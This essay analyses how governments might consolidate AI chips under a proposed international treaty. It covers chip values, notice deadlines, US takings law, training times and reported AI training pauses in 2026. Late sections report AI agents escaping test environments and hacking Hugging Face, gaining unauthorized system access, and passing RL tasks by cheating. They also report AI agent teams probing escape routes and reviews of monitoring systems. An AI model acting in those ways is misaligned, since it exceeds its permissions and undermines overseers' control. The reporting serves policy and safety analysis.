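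Buyers had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total kept growing at the same pace, it reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026. This figure could be well off, because the range around a typical estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* spans a factor of about two.

Nvidia's accounts provide a second view, in money. Its data-centre sales were $39.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and $75.2 billion a year later (NVIDIA, 2026). The growth rates in those releases imply sales of about $35.5 billion and $62.1 billion for the quarter before each. The Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Дохід NVIDIA зріс до 46,74 млрд дол* gives the figure for the quarter to July 2025, and Libnanews' *Nvidia* gives those for the quarters to October 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that these chips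 earn money at the same pace as the H100 in Zeoli's example and that a new chip is worth what its buyer paid.

| Quarter ended | Nvidia data-centre sales | Average age in late October 2026 | Share still to earn | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $35.5 billion | 1.9 years | 52% | $19 billion |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 1.6 years | 57% | $22 billion |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 1.4 years | 61% | $25 billion |
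| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 1.1 years | 66% | $34 billion |
| January 2026 | $62.1 billion | 0.9 years | 72% | $45 billion |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 0.6 years | 80% | $60 billion |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 0.4 years | 88% | $78 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 0.1 years | 96% | $103 billion |
| Total | $501 billion | | 77% | $386 billion |

Customers spent two-thirds of the $501 billion in the last twelve months. The sales include networking equipment but not other makers' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplies just over 60% of all AI computing power, so the value left for all makers might be as much as $640 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay less for them.

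These figures measure what owners paid for their chips, and chips earn far more than that at 2026 rents. If each of the 40 million H100-equivalents had the $36,000 of remaining value calculated above, the total would be about $1.4 trillion. That is too high, since many chips do not earn the market rent. Blockworks cites an analysis by Azeem Azhar that put AI computing revenue outside China at $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $1,600 for each of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, less than half of what each would have earned at the March contract rate. Companies such as Meta use their chips for their own products, which probably explains part of the gap. If every chip earned only $1,600 a quarter before running costs, the total remaining value would be nearer $460 billion.

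The remaining value of the world's AI chips is probably roughly $500 billion to $1 trillion. That is at least twice the worldwide compensation that Nacke and colleagues estimated for coal phase-outs, even though coal plants last far longer.

The large total depends on owners continuing to buy chips. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips stopped growing and owners only replaced old ones, the average age would rise from under two years to three. If owners stopped buying altogether, the installed chips would lose about half their value in two years, based on the pattern in the table. A halt to production would slow that loss by making old chips scarcer.

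## What consolidation would take from chip owners, and how soon

Owners would lose all of this value only if governments made them destroy their chips or keep them switched off for good. The most detailed published proposal would take much less. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. They fear that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their agreement would stop large training runs, but most chips could keep running existing models in monitored facilities.

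*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware and lists only this draft as including a policy of consolidating existing chips. The draft is therefore the main source of deadlines.

### The deadlines

The draft applies to any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether they are in one place or work together over a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Each country would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, list and consolidate all such clusters. Owners could keep smaller groups of chips where they are, provided they do not link them into a larger cluster.

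An appendix describes a staged plan with different dates:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Date in the staged plan | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | Monitoring begins, usually where the chips already are |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Monitoring begins |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Monitoring has begun, and owners are moving the chips to secured facilities |
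| 16 to 100 | Up to two years | Authorities track down the remaining clusters |

The last row seems to conflict with the 120-day rule. The main text would give a university with 64 H100s 120 days to consolidate them, but the appendix would apparently allow up to two years. Perhaps the 120 days are the deadline for owners, and the two years are for finding undeclared clusters. The appendix partly supports this reading, because its schedule has owners reporting every covered cluster by day 100.

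The difference between 120 days and two years matters if no monitored facility has room for the university's chips. An H100 with six years left to run is worth about $36,000 at 2026 rents. It would earn about 11% of that in 120 days and 55% in two years.

Scher and colleagues also suggest a slower start, as do the notes to the treaty published with the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Countries would have 10 days to consolidate clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Both texts warn that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips. A cluster of 20,000 chips could come under monitoring on day 1 or day 40, depending on which version governments adopted. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

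All these schedules begin with the biggest clusters because those could break the training limit within hours and are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. Authorities need longer to find small clusters, because a site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a shipping container.

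The relatively few large facilities that hold most AI chips would get the shortest notice, the reverse of what repaying owners would require. A notice period of 120 days happens to suit a chip of average age. Zeoli's example H100 takes about 17 months to earn back its $40,000 price, and the average H100-equivalent was sold about 13 months ago, leaving about four months. But 60% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so most of it would need longer.

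Owners would have some warning before day 1, because governments would first have to negotiate the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect AI companies to use that time to install security equipment, and governments to prepare buildings for chips that must be moved. The draft does not specify how long this should take.

### What owners would keep and lose

Owners would keep legal title to their chips. If a large data centre can be made secure, its chips would stay there and its owner would go on running it. Small owners would send their chips to a bigger facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this much of a burden, since cloud customers already rent chips they never see. That is a fair point for a start-up that does all its work remotely, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that bought its own machines to keep its data on the premises.

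The main loss is large-scale training. The draft measures training in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and sets these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

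Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. A company that rents out chips for inference could therefore continue much as before, while a company that builds new frontier models would lose the main reason it bought its clusters.

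Owners would also lose control over where their chips go. They would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. Governments would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. Even a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and its owner could not sell the parts without permission.

Moving chips also costs their owners income. If an H100 brings in $12,000 a year after running costs, a month offline costs its owner $1,000. The move could take longer than planned because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, countries may first have to build more data-centre space.

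An owner also couldn't be sure that one move would be enough. The agreement's technical body could ask a country to gather its chips into fewer places. In an emergency, its director could immediately lower the 16-chip limit for up to 30 days before the United States and China had to agree to the change. These powers make sense when dangerous training may need fewer chips each year, but they make the notice less reliable.

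### Four degrees of retirement

A government can stop a chip from being used for dangerous work without ending its useful life. What it might owe the owner depends on how much of the chip's use it restricts.

| Degree | What the chip may do | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Any lawful work, under inspection | Time, privacy and some control |
| Restricted use | Only work that technical limits allow | The difference between the best use and the permitted use |
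| Power-off | Nothing until the authorities allow it | Income for every month it stays off |
| Destruction | Nothing | All of the remaining value |

*Monitored use* could involve sending inspectors, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the owner's declared work. The direct cost to the owner may be small. But companies that want approval for medium-sized training runs would have to show inspectors their code and data, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

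*Restricted use* adds physical limits. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables can prevent training while still allowing inference. Authorities could also limit how fast the chips calculate. Some other proposals would restrict cluster size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (2025) would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and ban those above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both limits ten times higher. An owner with 200,000 H100s in one cluster would have to split it or slow it down under either plan, but could leave it whole under the MIRI draft.

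A training ban could also lower the rents that owners earn on chips that never did any training. A scheme that paid only for moved or switched-off chips would not compensate them for this loss. The draft might offset some of the loss, because it would also restrict research into more efficient chips, which would help old ones hold their value.

*Power-off* is the fallback when inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing. The owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors check that they stay off. MIRI's *Summary* is broader and says the whole facility must shut down. The wait could be long, because Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring devices built into chips could take two to five years to develop, though engineers might adapt existing chips in one or two. One year without income would cost the owner of the example H100 about $11,000 of the chip's $36,000 remaining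 value, and two years would cost $20,000.

*Destruction* would give the most security. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both their chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against destruction because they think inspectors can track chips well enough to let people keep using them.

Private owners could lose their chips because of what their government does. A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice, and during that time send its covered clusters abroad to approved custody or make them permanently unusable. In 12 months, the example H100 could earn about a third of its remaining value. If a country persistently broke the rules, the others might disable its chips or, according to the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, destroy them. Neither text says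 who would compensate an owner who had followed the rules.

### What the draft says about money

Scher and colleagues discuss payment mainly as a way to find chips. Governments could buy chips and put them in monitored facilities, or owners could keep their chips and accept help with storage. Cheap electricity could encourage owners to take part. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

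The appendix rates these programmes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000, and not useful at 10,000 or more. This makes sense if the aim is to find hidden chips, since nobody needs to pay the owner of a huge data centre to reveal its location. But it also means that the owners of the largest clusters, who have the most to lose, have less reason than smaller owners to expect a payment.

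Subsidized electricity would cover little of an owner's losses. An H100 and its share of the cooling draw about one kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, free electricity would save the owner about $900 a year, slightly less than what one month offline during a move would cost.

An outright purchase could cover everything, but the draft gives no formula for the price. Offers for the same chip would differ greatly depending on whether they were based on book value, remaining value or resale prices. The draft also doesn't specify whether a government should pay less to an owner who has already had a long notice period.

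### Whether notice can replace cash in American law

The draft mentions once that the government could centralize chips under the US Takings Clause, which lets it take private property for a public purpose if it pays. Zoning amortization is the closest American precedent for giving owners notice instead of cash. A court applying it to chips might accept a fairly short period, because the example H100 pays for itself in about 17 months, while the Los Angeles business in *Gage* had five years. Pennsylvania courts would reject even a generous period.

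Amortization would be a weak basis for a national chip law, though. When a city makes a business leave a site, the owner can usually move the equipment and reopen elsewhere, but a national limit on training would apply to the chips wherever they went. Zoning is also a state and local matter, and state courts disagree about amortization, so the government would have to defend a federal law under the general tests for takings.

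Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes two of these tests while discussing laws that would force AI companies to reveal trade secrets. A rule that removes all economically beneficial use of a property is automatically a taking. For less drastic rules, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the rule resembles an outright seizure.

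Monitoring alone would probably not require payment. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organizers onto farms, but it treated ordinary health and safety inspections differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be much less familiar, and an owner might argue that the exception does not cover them.

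Restrictions on use would normally fall under the more flexible test, where notice could help the government. Each month of income before the rule took effect would reduce the owner's loss. An owner who bought chips after the government announced the rule would also find it harder to claim that the rule was unexpected, as the Dutch power companies discovered. But even a long notice period would not guarantee that the government owed nothing.

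Power-off is harder to judge because the automatic test may not cover chips. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a dispute over beachfront land. The Court added that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless, at least if the goods are useful only for sale. A data centre's chips earn money by running, so their owner could argue that the remark does not apply to them. Musser describes a later case about tobacco companies' secret formulas in which one appeal judge applied the automatic test and another thought it should cover only land.

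In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends. A chip would not recover the value it lost during a temporary shutdown, and the example H100 would lose about two-thirds of its remaining value in 32 months. Its owner would have a good argument that courts should treat a temporary shutdown differently for an asset that depreciates so fast, though no court has to accept it.

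Data-centre developers are already testing in court how far governments can pause construction without paying them. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit over a Texas county's ban on new data-centre construction, with a takings-based claim for $100 million. The case concerns unbuilt data centres, so it may have little bearing on chips that already earn money.

Notice is least likely to replace cash when the government physically seizes property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the federal government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to support prices. The Supreme Court held that the government's duty to pay for property it takes covers movable property as well as land. The duty applied even though the growers kept a right to any profit left over from the government's sales. A government that gave chip owners two years'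 notice and then took the chips would therefore still have to pay for them, but it would pay less, because by then the example H100 would have only about $16,000 of its remaining $36,000 in value left to earn.

The payment might also be lower than the owner expected. American courts usually award an asset's market value rather than the profit its owner would have made. A working A100 earns its resale price in three to six months, so if a court relied on eBay prices for loose cards, the owner could do about as well from 120 days' notice as from immediate seizure with lawful compensation.

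Consolidation leaves owners with title and some income, so the government would argue that it is regulation, not seizure. Opponents would reply that control matters more than the label. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues this about Senator Sanders's proposed "one-time 50 percent tax" on AI firms, calling it an expropriation because the government would gain control. That plan would go much further than monitoring, but owners could make a similar complaint if their chips had to sit in someone else's building, could run only approved work and could not be moved without permission.

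A government can avoid the argument by buying what it wants to stop. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Stealing land in data center fight* describes an attempt by Nashville's mayor to block a data centre by taking the land a company had arranged to buy for it, and calls this an abuse of the power to take property. But the city would have to pay for land taken this way, while a construction ban might cost it nothing.

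The government's best defence for not paying might be that there was an emergency. Musser notes that governments can sometimes take property without compensation in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. A court might accept this defence for a cluster about to train a dangerous model, but would find it harder to accept for a university's 64 H100s, particularly if the government had let them run unmonitored for two years. American courts have little experience with compensation for technology restricted for national security reasons, since companies have usually challenged export bans on other constitutional grounds.

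The way owners claim compensation may matter as much as the amount. Musser recommends giving AI companies a way to seek compensation outside the ordinary courts. In the tobacco case, the appeals court struck down a state law that provided no way to compensate companies. In an earlier case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first. If a chip law included a similar system, consolidation could begin on time while arbitrators decided the compensation. Without one, a judge might suspend the deadline, and a suspension of a few months would roughly double the draft's 120-day notice period.

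## What frontier compute can do during a notice period

If a court suspended a consolidation deadline for four months, an H100 with six years left to run would earn its owner about $4,000 in that time. The harm to everyone else's security would depend on how people used the chips. Nobody can measure that harm directly, but analysts can estimate how many large training runs a cluster could finish before the deadline, how much training methods improve in the same months, and how many trained models stay in use afterwards.

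### How long a large training run takes

The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

training time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, after losing time to faults and to waiting for data from other chips. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

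Their estimates cover runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the MIRI draft. The last column below extends them to a run of 5×10²⁶ operations, about the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 5×10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
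| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |

The largest cluster in the table reaches the draft's limit in about 10,000 seconds. It needs 58 days for the 5×10²⁶ run, so a year's notice allows about six such runs and 120 days allows two. The owner could also use the whole year for one run about six times as large, which is probably the greater worry because bigger runs have driven much of the recent progress in AI.

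These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chips used 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, every run in the table would take two and a half times as long. The 5×10²⁶ run would then take the largest cluster 146 days, so that cluster could finish two such runs in a year and none in 120 days.

The world had roughly 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026. If 1% of them were in large clusters training frontier models full-time, they could finish about eight runs of 5×10²⁶ operations in 120 days and about 25 in a year, under the original assumptions.

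The same arithmetic probably explains the dates in the draft's staged plan. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring begins by day 10. A cluster of 100 chips needs 117 days, and monitoring begins by day 100. A cluster of 16 chips needs two years, and monitoring may take up to two years to begin. On this schedule, inspectors would reach most clusters just before the clusters could finish a banned run. They could not reach a cluster of 100,000 chips in time, so monitoring there would have to be ready before the rule took effect.

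Crossing 10²⁴ operations does not by itself make a model dangerous. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the point where they expect danger, to leave room for better methods. The number of possible 5×10²⁶ runs is a better guide to the risk, although nobody can predict which run, if any, would produce a dangerous model.

### How much AI improves in the same months

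Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year as researchers find more efficient methods. At that rate, matching a model that takes 5×10²⁶ operations today would take the 100,000-chip cluster 58 days now, 40 days after four months, 19 days after a year and about two days after three years. Over a year's notice, the cluster could train about eleven such models, compared with six without these efficiency gains.

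Better methods also help the owners of small clusters. Someone with 16 H100s who started today would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If they waited a year and then used the improved methods, they could train an equally capable model in eight months and finish four months sooner.

The threefold rate is a historical average, and a single idea can bring a much larger gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, or almost two years of progress at the average rate. Progress could also slow if governments restricted research from the first day of notice. The MIRI draft would do this because a fixed limit on training becomes weaker as methods improve.

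A new H100 earns less than half as much in its third year as in its first. But if training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, the same chip could help train nine times as many equally capable models in that third year. Later months of notice therefore tend to compensate the owner less than earlier ones while exposing the public to more risk.

Tests of finished models also show fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

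*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks they can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about four months on METR's earlier chart. The models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

A model's abilities can also change category within one notice period. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. By September it had put a newer model, Astra, in its highest category, "critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If a government had given a year's notice in February, about five months of it would still have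 remained.

### AI's part in speeding up AI research

The pace may be increasing. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on the company's training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. A year's notice would then cover as much progress as 16 months to three years did at the old pace.

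METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own work, though it was very unsure of that number. If the estimate is right, then without that help the company would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

A closure rule that stopped large training runs but allowed all inference would leave some of the acceleration of research in place, because existing models use inference to write code for researchers and analyse experiments. Researchers would still find it harder to make progress, since they need training runs to test many of their ideas.

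The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, and it took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index uses tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to Anthropic employees' informal estimates that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. People who write code that much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

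### What a four-month doubling would imply

If the length of task a model can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. The table starts from tasks that take a person one working week. The column for an eight-month doubling time shows a hypothetical slower trend.

| Notice period | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
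|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 12 months | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 36 months | 1,024 weeks (about 20 years) | 512 weeks (about 10 years) | 23 weeks |

For a four-month notice period, it hardly matters which column is right. Over three years, the fastest trend gives a result 45 times as large as the slowest, so a government that chose a three-year notice period would be taking a risk on a growth rate that nobody knows.

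Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should not extend METR's trend at all, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He finds that when people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their jobs, the models handle much shorter tasks than the forecasts suggest. The gap is also widening, because the length of task that models could manage inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict.

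But forecasters have also underestimated progress. According to thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

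Security risk does not necessarily grow in proportion to task length, so even a perfect forecast of task length would not directly give the risk. A model that can work alone for eight weeks might be no more dangerous than one that can work for a week if good safeguards contain it, or far more dangerous if the extra weeks let it complete an attack it would otherwise have to abandon.

A closure rule would also change the trend. If the government stopped chip production when it announced the rule, companies would have fewer new chips for training during the notice period. The table shows growth without an announcement, so its figures are probably too high for long notice periods under a strict agreement.

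### Why the harm can outlast the chips

A trained model remains after its owner switches off the chips that trained it, unlike the solvent workshop's fumes, which stop when the machine does. The model is a file of parameters, and anyone with a copy can run it on other chips. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. The groups of up to 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could run many models that took thousands of chips to train.

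Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot undo this for existing models. Developers have openly released the parameters of many models trained above the 10²⁴ limit, so people will keep using them. The draft's 10²³ limit on further training would prevent only large changes to these models, and the 100,000-chip cluster could reach that limit in 17 minutes.

Published training methods last in the same way. If a company finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the operations during the notice period and publishes it, every remaining chip in the world becomes more useful for training, even if the company's own data centre closes a month later.

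Training one dangerous model during the notice period could also cost chip owners as a group more than the period earned them. The MIRI draft lets most chips keep earning money from inference because it assumes that existing models are fairly safe to run. According to the draft, governments would have to control inference as well as training if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Owners might then have to keep their chips switched off. A year without power would cost the owner of the example H100 almost three times what four months of notice earns.

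The harm from a coal plant's extra year is much easier to predict. A 1,000-megawatt lignite plant that runs 60% of the time generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year and emits about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A second year adds roughly the same amount, and running the plant half as much would halve it. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air long after the plant closes. But officials can estimate the emissions before they set the deadline and require equal cuts elsewhere to offset them, whereas cancelling another training run cannot take back a released model.

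Most extra months of frontier training might pass without anything irreversible happening, but in one of them a company might train a model that can do serious damage and not realize it until later. Any estimate of the security risk has to include this small chance of very large harm, so a calm first half of the notice period is weak evidence of how dangerous the second half will be.

### Reasons to expect a small security cost

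Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably accept a year's notice. On the eight-month trend, models would go from one-week tasks to three-week tasks in that time, and Naam's evidence suggests they would manage less in ordinary workplaces. Many models have also passed 10²⁴ operations without causing a catastrophe, which is some reason for calm, though it is weaker evidence about models several times larger.

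Companies can use the time to make models safer. OpenAI tested its models in a simulation that tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while the newer Astra never did. Astra therefore behaved better in at least one important respect, although OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra is more capable when somebody deliberately misuses it.

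The risk from a notice period also depends on what other countries do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If Chinese companies kept training, an extra month of American training would bring a dangerous model closer by less than it would if everyone else had stopped. This is a good argument about a one-country rule, but it is much weaker under an agreement that both countries follow.

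Most of the risk in the training-time table comes from unsupervised training, which a notice period does not have to allow. The staged MIRI plan would put inspectors in the largest data centres from the first day. If they could rule out large training runs, owners would keep most of their income and the public would face much less danger. The remaining risk would come from existing models and from owners who hid chips or workloads.

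Inference still needs containment. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. In both cases the harm came from testing models, not from a new training run. The companies had reduced or removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incidents are a poor guide to ordinary customer use.

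A sudden shutdown would harm people who have nothing to do with frontier training. Customers who rely on existing models would lose them overnight, much as the workshop's customers would have nobody to clean their parts. Some uses of these models reduce danger. In the autumn, OpenAI's agents were testing the company's own defences when they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that attackers could use to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released corrected versions. If every data centre had been shut down, somebody else might have found the flaw first.

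Authorities also need time before they can check anything. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks. They also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A shorter deadline for declared owners would not reduce the danger from these hidden chips, which lasts until someone finds them.

These arguments support letting the chips stay and run much more strongly than they support letting large training continue. Customers need inference, inspectors need the hardware to stay where they can count it, and the owner needs income. None of them needs another 5×10²⁶ run before the deadline. A government could therefore stop frontier training at once and still give owners a year to move their chips, although companies that bought clusters for training would earn less during that year.

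### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 while their chips stayed in place. Most of the stopped training was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Companies use it to improve models after their first, broad training.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until it judged each kind of work safe to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research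 and work on customer products continued.

Dey points out in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic's pause seems to have covered less than OpenAI's. Anthropic stopped the riskiest reinforcement-learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. It also suspended outside cyber tests of those models and, for a shorter time, its own. By 31 August it had resumed most of this work. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes both pauses as responses to AI agents taking unauthorized actions on the internet during tests.

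Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in over 10% of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The inspection found faults that the company's normal checks had missed while the work was moving quickly.

OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which the company then closed, so some of the chips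 were used for security work.

The pauses were short compared with the training times above. A 100,000-chip cluster left idle for two weeks would lose about a quarter of a 5×10²⁶ run, or less if the owner used it for smaller runs. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace covers the period up to October, which includes the company's summer pause. A partial pause of a few weeks may therefore barely affect a company's progress over a year, though METR's measure is too coarse to rule out a small slowdown.

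The pauses do show that a company can stop a chosen kind of work without selling, moving or destroying its chips, and can restart it within weeks. An order to stop large training runs during a notice period could therefore take effect long before any chip has to move, but an owner could break it just as quickly. OpenAI decides for itself how long to pause internal training or hold back a model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company still did both when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

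Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the companies will give themselves enough time. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks they should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. That works for a company that wants to be careful, but it would be hard to turn into a deadline for one that does not.

Outsiders could check very little of this. They knew about the pauses mainly from the companies' own statements, which sometimes came late. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier.

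METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were reviewing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and were not asked to confirm that particular training runs had stopped. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

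METR had deeper access at Anthropic, including data on training and computing power, and arrived while the company's pause was probably still under way. In principle, someone with that access could compare the records with what the company said it had stopped. But METR's published findings are about how fast the models were improving, and readers can't check even those because of the missing evidence.

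Anthropic wrote that any coordinated slowdown across the industry should be "legible and verifiable", but its own pause did not meet that standard. Satellites and power meters would not have helped much, because they can show that a large cluster is running, but the building may draw almost as much power when its owner stops a training run and uses the chips for inference. To enforce a training halt during a notice period, a government would need inspectors with access to the chips' work records from the first day.

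## How owners act between an announcement and its deadline

Once an owner knows the deadline, he has new reasons to train large models, buy more chips, sell some abroad or leave some undeclared. Inspectors with access to work records could stop only the training, and only on the chips he has declared.

The solvent workshop's machine has five years of work left at one shift a day, and its owner normally doesn't want to wear it out sooner. Once the city announces that the machine must stop in two years, the work it could have done in years three to five is worth nothing to him. If he can find the customers, he will run two shifts a day and get four years of work out of it before the deadline. The ban then spares the neighbours one year of fumes instead of three. He could also sell the machine to someone in a town without a ban, or hide it in a shed. If he expects the city to pay for every machine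 still running at the deadline, he may want to buy a second one.

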